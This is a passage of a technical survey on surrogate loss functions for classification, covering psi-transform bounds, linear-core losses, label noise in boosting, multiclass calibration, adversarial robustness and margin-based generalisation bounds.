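The sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(kv), is not convex, so its gap needs a separate calculation. The conditional risk is 1 − (2η − 1) tanh(kα), which for η above 1/2 approaches 1 − θ as the score grows. Among scores with the wrong sign, the lowest risk is 1, attained at zero. The gap is θ, which is already convex, so the sigmoid loss has the same ψ as the hinge loss. In practice, however, a learner may fail to find a function with low sigmoid risk because the training problem is not convex.

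The last two columns of the table give the largest excess error that each ψ allows for two values of the excess surrogate risk.

| Loss | Best score for η > 1/2 | ψ(θ) | Limit at 0.02 | Limit at 0.0002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | 1 | θ | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Sigmoid | none | θ | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2η − 1 | θ² | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 | 0.020 |
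| Logistic, ln(1 + e^(−2v)) | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)] | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Reducing the excess surrogate risk by a factor of 100 reduces the limit on excess error by the same factor for the hinge and sigmoid losses, but only by a factor of 10 for the others. The larger limits come from the losses themselves rather than from the proof. For example, if η = 0.6 at every input and every score is just below zero, the excess error is 0.2 but the excess exponential risk is only about 0.02.

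The table does not rank the losses, because they have different scales. Multiplying the exponential loss by ten leaves the best scores unchanged and multiplies ψ by ten, so the limit on the excess error at an excess risk of 0.02 falls from 0.20 to 0.06 with no change in the classifier. The same function can also have different excess risks under different losses. In the earlier example with η = 0.7 and a score of 0.01 everywhere, the excess hinge risk is 0.396 and the excess exponential risk is 0.080, yet the limits on the excess error are almost equal, at 0.396 and 0.391. The more meaningful comparison is whether ψ grows in proportion to θ or to θ² near zero, because rescaling a loss does not affect this.

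### When the learner also chooses the inputs

The ψ-inequality compares functions of the same inputs. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*, studied a harder problem in which sensors can transmit only a summary of their measurements, and the learner must choose both the summary and the score function.

Suppose two diagnoses are equally common and a clinic can afford only one of two tests. Test A gives η = 0.8 or η = 0.2 for every patient, so its Bayes error is 0.2. Test B determines the diagnosis for half the patients and leaves η = 1/2 for the rest, so its Bayes error is 0.25. Test A is better, but the lowest exponential risk is 0.8 with test A and only 0.5 with test B. The lowest logistic risk is also higher with test A, at 0.50 compared with 0.35. The lowest hinge risk ranks the tests correctly, at 0.4 with test A and 0.5 with test B,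 because it is always twice the Bayes error.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that this is a general limitation. The lowest surrogate risk is the negative of a measure of how far apart the two class distributions are. The hinge loss corresponds to the variational distance, as the 0–1 loss does, while the exponential loss corresponds to the Hellinger distance. Under some technical conditions, joint training is consistent if and only if the loss ranks all summaries in the same order as the Bayes error. The hinge loss meets this condition, but the exponential and logistic losses do not, although all three are calibrated.

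### Why curvature at zero matters

For a convex calibrated loss and η above 1/2, ψ(θ) is the largest reduction in risk that a positive score can achieve compared with a score of zero. Writing out the conditional risk at η = (1 + θ)/2 splits that reduction into a benefit and a cost:

φ(0) − C_η(α) = (θ/2)[φ(−α) − φ(α)] − ½[φ(α) + φ(−α) − 2φ(0)].

The benefit comes from the slope of the loss. For small α it is about θsα, where s = −φ′(0). The cost comes from the bend of the loss around zero and disappears if the loss is straight between −α and α. If the loss has second derivative c > 0 at zero, the cost is about cα²/2. The difference θsα − cα²/2 is largest at α = θs/c, which gives

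ψ(θ) ≈ s²θ²/(2c) for small θ.

The exponential loss has s = c = 1, which gives θ²/2, and the truncated quadratic loss has s = c = 2, which gives θ². When the labels at an input are nearly balanced, the loss's curvature keeps the best score small. The best score and the benefit per unit of score are then both proportional to θ, so their product is proportional to θ².

Bartlett and colleagues prove a related lower bound that does not need a second derivative. Let α be the smallest positive score at which φ(α) + φ(−α) − 2φ(0) reaches θsα/2. Then ψ(θ) is at least θsα/2. A loss that curves less but has the same slope at zero reaches that level at a larger α, which raises the bound.

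They also use a family of losses that isolates the effect. Each has the form −2v + |v|^p plus a constant that keeps it nonnegative, with p > 1. All have slope −2 at zero, and a larger p makes the loss flatter there. For a score α > 0 the benefit is 2θα and the cost is α^p, so

ψ(θ) = (p − 1)(2θ/p)^(p/(p−1)).

With p = 1.5, ψ is proportional to θ³, and an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 limits the excess error to 0.26. The limit is 0.14 with p = 2 and 0.05 with p = 4, where ψ is proportional to θ^(4/3).

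At p = 1 the loss has a corner at zero. The cost α then exceeds the benefit 2θα whenever θ is below 1/2, so no positive score is better than zero. The previous section's example with a corner, e^(−2v) up to zero and e^(−v) beyond, fails in the same way for η between 1/3 and 2/3. For larger η its best score is ⅓ ln(η/(2(1 − η))), so that beyond θ = 1/3

ψ(θ) = 1 − (3/2)[2η²(1 − η)]^(1/3), with η = (1 + θ)/2.

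An excess surrogate risk of 0.02 then allows an excess error of 0.51.

### Smooth losses with a straight centre

Suppose a convex loss is straight, with slope −s, for all margins between −b and b. At a score of b the bend costs nothing and the benefit is exactly sbθ. Since ψ(θ) is the largest reduction over all scores,

ψ(θ) ≥ sbθ,

and the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by sb. The argument uses nothing about the loss outside [−b, b] except convexity. The hinge loss has s = b = 1, and its corner at a margin of 1 plays no part in the guarantee.

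Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, use this freedom to remove the corner. Their losses, published in April 2026, have a straight centre and curved tails whose slopes match it where they join. The exponential version is

- 2 − v for margins between −1 and 1,
- e^(1−v) for margins above 1,
- 2 + e^(−1−v) for margins below −1.

The slope is −1 on both sides of each join, so the loss is convex and differentiable everywhere. When η is above 1/2, the best score is 1 + ½ ln(η/(1 − η)), and substituting it gives ψ(θ) = θ + 1 − √(1 − θ²). This is the sum of the transforms of the hinge and exponential losses.

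The motivation is training speed. After T steps, standard gradient methods bring a smooth convex objective within about 1/T of its minimum, but guarantee only about 1/√T for an objective with corners. With the logistic loss, an optimisation error of 1/T can mean an excess classification error of about 1/√T, because its guarantee contains a square root. The hinge loss has no square root in its guarantee, but its optimisation error is only guaranteed to be about 1/√T, so both losses give the same rate. A smooth loss with a linear ψ gives an excess classification error of about 1/T. These rates cover only the error from stopping the optimisation early. Curvature can help to reduce the separate error from a finite sample.

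Earlier results seemed to exclude such a loss. In *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that the guarantee for smooth margin losses has exactly a square-root rate. They built on Frongillo and Waggoner's 2021 proof that the rate is no better than a square root for losses that are strongly convex near the relevant point, and linear for calibrated piecewise-linear losses. In December 2025, the doctoral thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* still described a "striking dichotomy" between the two kinds of loss.

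The theorem of Mao and colleagues assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable with a positive second derivative at zero. It does not cover the linear-core losses, whose second derivative there is zero. The square root comes from curvature that does not vanish, as the later discussion in *Linear-Core Surrogates* makes clear, although the paper's introduction mistakenly attributes it to "vanishing curvature".

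Mohri and Zhong also calculated the excess risks exactly for a single input with η between 0.5001 and 0.6, using straight centres of different widths. With b between 0.1 and 5, the excess error was proportional to the excess surrogate risk. With b = 10⁻⁵, the results matched the square-root behaviour of the logistic loss. For the exponential version, the formula

ψ(θ) = bθ + 1 − √(1 − θ²)

accounts for this pattern. The linear term is the larger one only when θ is below about 2b. With b = 10⁻⁵, that happens only for values of η closer to 1/2 than any in the calculation. A very narrow straight centre therefore has a linear guarantee in theory but almost no practical benefit.

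For two classes, the loss behind distance-weighted discrimination, a method Marron and Todd introduced in 2002, already combined smoothness with a linear guarantee, although Mohri and Zhong present their family as the first explicit one to do so. Bartlett and colleagues include this loss among their examples. For a constant r > 0 and margin v, it equals (2 − v/r)/r when v ≤ r and 1/v when v > r. The two pieces meet with the same slope, −1/r², and the loss is linear on [−r, r], so ψ(θ) ≥ θ/r. Bartlett and colleagues give θ/r as the transform itself, but the exact value is slightly larger because the best score lies beyond r. For r = 1, the exact transform is the same as that of the exponential linear-core loss.

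Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, had meanwhile found a general construction for any problem with finitely many possible predictions. They start with H, the lowest achievable risk, of a smooth loss, add the lowest achievable classification error, and then derive a loss whose H is this sum. The new loss's excess surrogate risk splits into a nonnegative part and a weighted average of the excess errors of the possible predictions. With N predictions, the largest weight is at least 1/N, so choosing the prediction with that weight gives a linear bound. For two labels, the excess error is at most twice the excess surrogate risk. Mohri and Zhong note that the two-label version belongs to their own family.

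### What the best score reveals about η

With the hinge loss, a user can learn only which label is more likely, even from a perfectly trained classifier, because the best score is 1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. ψ does not capture this drawback. With the exponential loss, a user can recover the probability from the best score α as η = 1/(1 + e^(−2α)). A doctor who wants to treat every patient with at least a one-in-three chance of disease can then move the threshold from 0 to −0.35. With the hinge loss, the doctor would have to train a new classifier that weights the two kinds of mistake differently.

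η can still be recovered from the best score of a loss with a linear ψ. For the exponential linear-core loss, the best score when η is above 1/2 is 1 + ½ ln(η/(1 − η)), which determines η exactly. Cao and colleagues prove that their losses allow this recovery in general, which refutes an earlier conjecture that no loss could combine probability estimates with a linear bound.

The hinge loss has a compensating advantage in kernel methods, including the support vector machine, because it can produce sparse solutions, which are faster to use. A kernel classifier scores a new input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, so it needs only the training examples with nonzero weights, called support vectors. A sparse solution has few of them. At the trained solution, an example's weight is proportional to the slope of φ at its margin, so examples on the flat part of the hinge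 loss have zero weight.

In a large sample where η = 0.7 for every patient in some region, the hinge loss brings the scores there close to 1. The 30 per cent of patients without the disease then have margins near −1, where the loss is sloped, so all of them become support vectors and pull the scores down. An equal number of patients with the disease must pull the scores up, and the other patients with the disease lie just beyond the corner, on the flat part. About 60 per cent of the patients in the region therefore become support vectors, which agrees with Steinwart's theorem that the fraction over the whole sample approaches twice the Bayes error.

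In *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, Bartlett and Tewari (2007) worked out how far a convex loss can offer both sparseness and conditional probability estimates. They proved that if the best score identifies some value η₁ below 1/2, then in the limit all training examples at inputs with η between η₁ and 1 − η₁ become support vectors. A user can therefore regain sparseness only by giving up probability estimates near 0 and 1, not by giving up those near 1/2 while keeping more extreme ones.

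Their example of a compromise mixes the hinge loss with its square:

φ(v) = ⅓ max(0, 1 − v)² + ⅔ max(0, 1 − v).

The mixture's best score is 2(2η − 1) for η between 1/4 and 3/4, −1 below that range, and 1 above it. The table shows the limiting fraction of examples that become support vectors at inputs with a given η. The figures for the hinge loss and the mixture assume a suitable kernel and a penalty on the size of f that shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

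| Loss | Values of η it reveals | η = 0.7 | η = 0.9 | η = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | none | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mixture | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Squared hinge (truncated quadratic) | all | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exponential | all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The exponential loss is never flat, so every example becomes a support vector, even where the labels are certain. The linear-core loss with exponential tails is never flat either, so it lacks the sparseness of the hinge loss, though it keeps the linear guarantee.

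The mixture suits a user who needs accurate probabilities for doubtful cases but only a label for clear ones. It is about half as sparse as the hinge loss where η is above 3/4 or below 1/4, and not sparse at all in between. Its second derivative at zero is 2/3, so its ψ is 4θ²/3 for θ up to 1/2. Its guarantee is therefore a square-root one, even though it can estimate η only between 1/4 and 3/4.

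## Where the guarantee weakens: limited models, label noise, many classes, altered inputs

In the ψ-inequality, excess surrogate risk is measured from R_φ\*, but a learner limited to a class F, such as the linear functions, can at best reach the lowest surrogate risk in F. If that risk is well above R_φ\*, the inequality still holds but allows a large classification error. The function in F that minimizes surrogate risk may then make many more mistakes than another function in F.

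### A linear model that gets most labels wrong

Suppose the input is a single number x, which equals 1 or −1 with probability 0.45 each and 10 or −10 with probability 0.05 each. The label is the sign of x at ±1 and the opposite sign at ±10. Among linear score functions f(x) = wx + b, a positive w with b = 0 achieves the lowest error, 0.1, because it is wrong only at ±10.

Because the distribution is symmetric, a learner with a convex loss can set b = 0 without raising the minimum surrogate risk. The surrogate risk is then 0.9φ(w) + 0.1φ(−10w), and its slope at w = 0 is 0.9φ′(0) − φ′(0) = −0.1φ′(0). Every convex calibrated loss has φ′(0) < 0, so this slope is positive and the minimum lies at a negative w. For the hinge loss, the minimum is at w = −0.1, where the surrogate risk is 0.99 and the classification error is 0.9. The rare inputs determine the sign of w because their margins change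 ten times as fast with w as those of the common inputs.

The lowest hinge risk over all functions is zero here, so the ψ-inequality guarantees only that the excess error is at most 0.99, which is of little use. Adding x³ as a second feature enlarges the class enough to remove the problem. The learner can then choose f(x) = (91x − x³)/90, which has a margin of 1 at all four inputs and a hinge risk of zero.

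No linear classifier is perfect in this example, but a surrogate loss can fail even when the class contains a classifier that achieves the Bayes error. In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2024) prove that for any convex calibrated loss, there are a distribution and a class of this kind for which minimizing the surrogate loss gives a worse classifier. Random label noise can produce such a case.

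### Random label noise

Many boosting algorithms, including AdaBoost, minimise a convex surrogate loss by adjusting the weight of one base classifier at a time. Researchers had often seen AdaBoost do badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that its exponential loss puts too much weight on mislabelled examples. Later algorithms used losses that grow more slowly, such as LogitBoost's logistic loss and MadaBoost's loss, which is linear for negative margins.

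A change of convex loss cannot cure the problem in general, as Long and Servedio (2010) showed in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, the full version of a 2008 conference paper. Their theorem covers every convex loss that never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and tends to zero for large margins. For any such loss and any noise rate q between 0 and 1/2, they construct a sample of four examples, all with the label +1:

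- one at (1, 0),
- two at (δ, −δ),
- one at (δ, 5δ).

The two base classifiers output the coordinates x₁ and x₂, so the weighted vote is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Using x₁ alone labels every example correctly, with a normalised margin of at least δ. The noise then flips each label with probability q, but +1 remains the more likely label at every input, so the sign of x₁ is still the Bayes rule.

Take the exponential loss with q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The best score at every input would be ½ ln 9 = 1.10. A much larger w₁ would be costly, because the example at (1, 0) would then have a large negative margin whenever its label is flipped. But with w₁ near 1.3 and w₂ = 0, the other three examples have scores of only about 0.06. Raising w₂ increases the score at (δ, 5δ) five times as fast as it lowers the score at each copy of (δ, −δ), so the surrogate risk falls. The minimum is at w₁ = 1.27 and w₂ = 2.01:

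| Example | Copies | Score | Predicted label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.27 | +1 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1 | 0.57 | +1 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 2 | −0.04 | −1 |

The trained classifier misclassifies half the sample. Its exponential risk is 0.839, lower than the minimum of 0.866 using x₁ alone.

With the same δ, the exponential loss still fails at a noise rate of 1 per cent but succeeds at 0.5 per cent. In the theorem, δ is chosen after the noise rate, so the result does not rule out tolerance of noise at rates that depend on the margin. Long and Servedio leave that possibility open.

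The theorem excludes the hinge loss because of its corner, but the hinge loss also fails on this sample. At q = 0.1, the weights that minimize it are 1 and 3.8, which give the two copies of (δ, −δ) a score of −0.14. The exponential linear-core loss of Mohri and Zhong has a linear ψ and meets all the theorem's conditions, so a linear ψ does not prevent this failure.

Stopping early does not help either. Long and Servedio rotate the sample so that the minimum lies on a coordinate axis, and the algorithm reaches it in the first round. They use a different sample to show that fixing a limit on the total weight in advance can leave the error close to one half. This result is weaker evidence about noise because the same failure occurs with clean labels. The margins in that sample are so small that the loss is almost a straight line over the range the limit allows.

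Long and Servedio also ran experiments with base classifiers that output only +1 or −1, a case the theorem does not cover. Each dataset had 4,000 examples with 21 binary features, and a simple majority vote of the features always gave the correct label. They then flipped each label with probability 0.1 and ran 100 rounds of boosting. The average training error over 100 datasets was 33 per cent for AdaBoost, 30 per cent for LogitBoost and 27 per cent for MadaBoost.

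This agrees with the ψ-transform bound. In the four-example sample, an unrestricted function can give every input a score of 1.10, for an exponential risk of 0.6. The best linear function's risk is 0.239 higher, and for that difference the ψ-transform allows an excess error of up to 0.65. The actual excess error, measured on noisy labels, is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Proofs that boosting is consistent typically assume that combinations of the base classifiers can approach the lowest surrogate risk over all functions, and here they cannot.

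The theorem shows that choosing a suitable convex loss cannot make boosting robust to random noise for every set of base classifiers. Some boosting algorithms instead arrange the base classifiers in a branching program, which sends each example along a path of successive tests. These algorithms tolerate any noise rate below 1/2, and on the four-example sample they reach perfect accuracy if the rate is below 1/4.

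Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, reply that the class of linear separators causes the failure, not the losses or the algorithms. They are right that a richer class removes the failure, but minimising the 0–1 loss over the same linear class would also find a correct classifier. The failure therefore requires both a convex loss and a limited class.

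The choice of convex loss can still matter in practice. Mohri and Zhong report that their linear-core loss outperformed the usual multiclass logistic loss by 2.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 images with label noise that depended on the image.

### Constraints on the classifier

Sometimes the class of classifiers is limited for reasons unrelated to the data. A lender may require that a better credit record never turns an approval into a refusal, or a law may require equal approval rates for two groups. Kitagawa and colleagues study such rules, which restrict the set of inputs that may receive a positive label but otherwise let the scores vary freely between −1 and 1.

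In one example, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, and their probabilities of a positive label are η = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. A classifier may label an input positive only if it also labels all larger inputs positive. This constraint excludes the Bayes rule, which is positive only at 0. The best permitted rule labels everything negative and has an error of 0.47. Minimising the hinge loss gives this rule, but minimising the exponential or truncated quadratic loss gives the rule that labels everything positive, which has an error of 0.53.

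The gap function from the binary theory explains the difference. For a given set of inputs labelled positive, the lowest surrogate risk is R_φ\* plus the average gap over the wrongly labelled inputs. Labelling everything negative is wrong only at input 0, where θ = |2η − 1| = 0.8, while labelling everything positive is wrong at the other two inputs, where θ is 0.4 and 0.6.

With the hinge loss, the gap equals θ, so the comparison is between 0.8 and 1.0, the same as for classification error. With the exponential loss, the comparison is between 0.40 and 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28. The order reverses because a curved ψ gives too much weight to the input whose label is most certain.

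Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, for constraints of this kind, hinge losses are the only surrogates that always lead to the best permitted rule. On scores between −1 and 1, the linear-core losses equal the hinge loss plus a constant, so they have the same minimisers. If a permitted rule achieves the Bayes error, any calibrated loss leads to the best permitted rule.

The hinge loss no longer has this guarantee when the score function must also have a particular form, as the two linear examples show. Kitagawa and colleagues give a sufficient condition for keeping the guarantee. When the constraint is monotonicity, monotone functions with values between −1 and 1 meet that condition.

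The hinge risk of a function with values between −1 and 1 equals twice the average error of the classifiers obtained by thresholding it at every level in that range. Thresholding a monotone function always gives a permitted classifier, so its hinge risk is at least twice the lowest error of any permitted classifier. A monotone function can reach this minimum by jumping from −1 to 1, but a linear function cannot jump and so may not reach it. For monotone functions, minimising the average hinge loss on a sample is also a linear programme, which is much easier than minimising the number of mistakes.

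### Bounds for a fixed class

In 2022 Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds, which compare a function with the best in its own class instead of the best of all functions. (H stands for the hypothesis set, written F here.) Let R_F\* be the lowest classification error in F and R_φ,F\* the lowest surrogate risk. The bounds have the form

R(f) − R_F\* + M(F) ≤ Γ(R_φ(f) − R_φ,F\* + M_φ(F)),

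where Γ is an increasing concave function with Γ(0) = 0. The term M_φ(F) is the minimizability gap,

M_φ(F) = R_φ,F\* − E[inf over f in F of C_η(x)(f(x))].

The expectation is the lowest average risk the learner could achieve by using a different function from F at each input. M_φ(F) is therefore the extra risk from having to use the same function everywhere. M(F) is the same quantity for the 0–1 loss.

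Adding the minimizability gap makes each side the average over inputs of the excess conditional risk relative to the best function in F at that input. The rest of the argument follows the proof of the ψ-inequality.

The gap is zero when one function in F is the best in F at every input, or when functions in F come arbitrarily close to this. For the usual losses, this holds if F contains all functions. It also holds for any F if the population has only one input.

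The last case shows how the new bounds can be tighter. Suppose the one input has η = 1 and F allows only scores between −0.5 and 0.5. The lowest hinge risk in F is 0.5, at a score of 0.5. A learner that reaches it has an excess surrogate risk of 0.5 compared with all functions, so the ψ-inequality allows an excess error of 0.5. The H-consistency bound has Γ(t) = 2t and a zero gap, so it correctly gives an excess error of zero.

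Zhong's thesis, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives such bounds for linear functions w·x + b with |b| ≤ B. At x = 0 the score is b, so it lies between −B and B. For the hinge loss, this changes ψ(θ) from θ to min(B, 1)θ. For the exponential loss, ψ is unchanged up to θ = (e^(2B) − 1)/(e^(2B) + 1) and continues as a straight line beyond it.

If the weights and the intercept b are unlimited, the H-consistency bound reduces to the ψ-inequality. Linear functions can then take any value at any single input, so M_φ(F) equals the whole approximation error, R_φ,F\* − R_φ\*. In the example with inputs at ±1 and ±10, the hinge minimiser has no excess surrogate risk within the linear class, but M_φ(F) is 0.99. The bound therefore allows an error up to 0.89 above that of the best linear classifier, and the actual difference is 0.8.

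The same example proves that any bound for linear functions that holds for every distribution must include the gap. The thesis describes the gap as a property of the class and the distribution that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". A user can rarely tell whether a low surrogate risk relative to the class means a low classification error.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a classifier usually computes a score f_k for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss depends on all the scores and on the true class y. Tewari and Bartlett (2007) extended calibration to this setting in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* and found that several natural generalisations of good binary losses are not calibrated.

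With a calibrated loss, a tie for the highest score can be optimal only if the tied classes are equally likely. Two scores that sum to zero can tie only when both are zero, so the binary test needs only the derivative of φ at zero. With three such scores, two classes can tie at 1 while the third has −2, so the shape of φ away from zero also matters.

Tewari and Bartlett give the example φ(v) = max(1 − 2v, 2 − v, 0), which passes the binary test because its slope at zero is −1. They use it in a method that sums φ(−f_k) over the wrong classes and requires the scores to sum to zero. If the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best scores are 1, 1 and −2, so the first two classes tie even though the first is more likely. The tie occurs because φ has a corner at −1, which does not affect calibration in the binary case.

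A popular multiclass hinge loss, due to Crammer and Singer, fails in a simpler way. Its value is

max(0, 1 + (highest score of a wrong class) − f_y).

Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so that the best prediction is class 1, with an error of 0.6. If all scores are equal, the loss is 1 whatever the true class. Now raise the score of class 1 by s, with s at most 1. The loss falls to 1 − s when class 1 is correct and rises to 1 + s otherwise, so the expected loss is

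0.4(1 − s) + 0.6(1 + s) = 1 + 0.2s.

Favouring the most likely class raises the expected loss. Favouring either of the other classes raises it more, to 1 + 0.4s, but the extra 0.4s vanishes as s approaches zero. A sequence of classifiers can therefore approach the minimum expected loss while always predicting class 2, with an error of 0.7.

The same thing happens whenever no class has a probability above 1/2. Let i be the class with the highest score, p_i its probability, and s its lead over the next class. The expected loss is at least

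p_i(1 − s) + (1 − p_i)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p_i)s,

which is never below 1 if p_i is at most 1/2. Equal scores are then optimal. With two classes the more likely one always has a probability of at least 1/2, so the problem does not arise. Replacing the hinge by a smooth convex φ does not help, because the slope at zero leads to the same comparison.

Tewari and Bartlett's results for four methods are as follows. "Yes" means that the method is calibrated with that choice of φ.

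| Method | Loss when the true class is y | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crammer and Singer | largest φ(f_y − f_k) over wrong classes k | no | no | no |
| Weston and Watkins | sum of φ(f_y − f_k) over wrong classes k | no | yes | yes |
| Lee, Lin and Wahba | sum of φ(−f_k) over wrong classes k, scores sum to zero | yes | yes | yes |
| True class only | φ(f_y), scores sum to zero | no | no | no |

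The last method fails when some class has zero probability at an input. If the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the scores are s, s and −2s, the exponential loss approaches zero as s grows, even though the first two classes remain tied.

The multiclass logistic loss used for most neural networks does not have this problem, because the scores that minimize its expected value determine the probability of every class. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves H-consistency bounds for this loss and shows that, in general, no useful bound of this kind exists for Crammer and Singer's method with a convex φ.

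An inconsistent loss can still be the better choice when the function class is limited. In *Consistency vs. Realizable H-Consistency* (2013), Long and Servedio discuss Crammer and Singer's loss alongside a consistent logistic loss. They study what a loss guarantees when some function in the class makes no mistakes, rather than whether it is consistent. According to Zhong's thesis, their experiments showed that a loss suited to the class can do significantly better than a consistent one. Zhong also proves bounds for Crammer and Singer's method under the same no-mistakes assumption.

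### Inputs altered by an adversary

Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see can change a neural network's prediction. Researchers model this with an adversary who knows the label and may move each input by a distance of at most r. The adversarial error is the probability that the adversary can cause a mistake. Adversarial training minimises the corresponding surrogate risk, which is the expected value of the highest loss φ(y f(x′)) over all points x′ within r of x.

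Meunier and coauthors proved in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for this problem on every distribution. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives an example in which the inputs are spread uniformly over a ball of radius r and both labels are equally likely everywhere. A constant classifier has an adversarial error of 1/2, because moving the input never changes its prediction. A function that equals 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it equals −1/n, has an adversarial error of 1. The adversary can move any input with label +1 to the centre and leave inputs with label −1 where they are, which makes every prediction wrong.

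The surrogate risk of this function is φ(−1/n), which converges to φ(0) as n grows. For a convex loss, φ(0) is also the minimum, because at η = 1/2 the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0), and the adversary can only raise the risk. The surrogate risk therefore converges to its minimum while the adversarial error stays at 1.

Calibration does not constrain the sign of the score where η = 1/2, but under attack that sign matters because an adversary can exploit a change of sign. Frank shows that, for continuous losses that never increase and tend to zero, ordinary consistency holds exactly when H(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. Consistency under attack for every distribution also requires H(1/2) < φ(0).

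A convex loss cannot satisfy this last condition, but some nonconvex losses do. The ramp loss min(1, max(0, 1 − v/ρ)), for example, falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to ρ. When η = 1/2, a score of ρ has an expected loss of 1/2, compared with 1 for a score of zero, so scores near zero are no longer optimal. The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(kv) is also nonconvex, but it fails the condition because its values at v and −v always average 1, its value at zero.

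Convex losses can still be consistent under attack for particular distributions. Frank gives a condition for when this happens, assuming the inputs have a probability density. Each classifier corresponds to the set of inputs it labels +1, and that set is optimal if the classifier has the lowest adversarial error. Two optimal sets are equivalent if every set that contains their intersection and lies within their union is also optimal. A convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is consistent under attack exactly when all the optimal sets are equivalent. The ball example fails this condition because labelling everything +1 and labelling everything −1 are both optimal, but most sets in between are not.

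The condition can also be stated in a form that resembles the binary theory. Let η\* be the probability of the label +1 at a point after the adversary has moved the inputs in the most damaging way. The optimal classifiers are all equivalent if and only if, for at least one such attack, η\* equals 1/2 with probability zero.

Frank considers failures of this condition atypical, but they can occur without noisy labels. Suppose the positive inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the negative inputs are uniform on [1.5, 2.5], and the two labels are equally common. With r = 0.75, the adversary can move both groups onto [0.75, 1.75], where η\* is 1/2 everywhere, even though every original label was certain. This example needs a strong adversary, since the groups could not meet if r were below 0.25.

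Frank also proves bounds on the rate of convergence. If η\* is always at least b away from 1/2 and the loss meets mild conditions, the excess adversarial error is at most the excess adversarial surrogate risk divided by φ(0) − H(1/2 − b). This divisor is 0.2 for the exponential loss with b = 0.3. For the ramp loss it is 1/2 even with b = 0, so the bound holds for all distributions.

A further bound covers convex losses on any distribution for which they are consistent under attack, but the bound depends on the distribution. Zhong's thesis concludes that the losses commonly used in adversarial training have no useful H-consistency bound, which is correct for bounds that must hold for every distribution. Frank's results show that a guarantee is possible for many individual distributions. It is not known whether Frank's bounds are the best possible.

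## Why small weights can matter more than few weights

The ψ-transform does not bound the gap between a classifier's performance on the training sample and on new examples. The VC bound on this gap is too loose to be useful when a network has more weights than training examples. In his 1996 conference paper, Bartlett showed that limiting the size of the weights can give a useful bound even for such a network.

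The networks consist of sigmoid units, each of which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth, bounded S-shaped function. Training usually minimised the squared error against targets of +1 and −1, which pushes outputs towards the right sign and away from zero. Suppose the average of (1 − y f(x))² over the sample is s. For any γ less than 1, every example with a margin y f(x) below γ has a squared error above (1 − γ)², so such examples make up at most s/(1 − γ)² of the sample. If the average squared error is 0.05, at most 20 per cent of the examples have margins below 0.5.

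### A dimension that depends on scale

The VC dimension does not depend on how far an output is from zero. Limiting the size of the output weights does not change it either, because scaling them all down shrinks the margins but changes no prediction.

The fat-shattering dimension takes this into account. A class of functions γ-shatters the points x₁, …, x_d if there are levels t₁, …, t_d such that, however we mark each point "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least γ above tᵢ at every xᵢ marked "above" and at least γ below tᵢ at every xᵢ marked "below". The fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is the largest number of points that the class can γ-shatter. It never rises as γ increases.

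Consider all functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. Their VC dimension is infinite, because a low enough zigzag can change sign between any points we choose. To γ-shatter two points, though, the class needs one function that is high at the first and low at the second, and another that does the reverse. If the points are a distance s apart, the slope limit requires

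t₁ − t₂ + 2γ ≤ s and t₂ − t₁ + 2γ ≤ s.

Adding the two inequalities gives s ≥ 2γ. The interval can hold at most 1 + 1/(2γ) such points, which is 6 for γ = 0.1 and 51 for γ = 0.01. So the dimension is finite at every scale, although the VC dimension is infinite. The full 1998 version of Bartlett's paper uses the same approach for inputs in a general metric space, where it bounds the error of classifiers whose decision boundary is far from the training examples.

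Bartlett's main example is the class of two-layer networks with any number of hidden units and a limit A on the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. This class has infinite VC dimension, but its fat-shattering dimension, fat(γ), is finite for every γ > 0.

### The bound and its proof

Fix γ between 0 and 1 and a failure probability δ below 1/2. Bartlett proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every f in the class satisfies

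R(f) < (fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + √( (2/n) [d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)] ),

where d = fat(γ/16). An example has a margin below γ if its predicted label is wrong or its output is within γ of zero.

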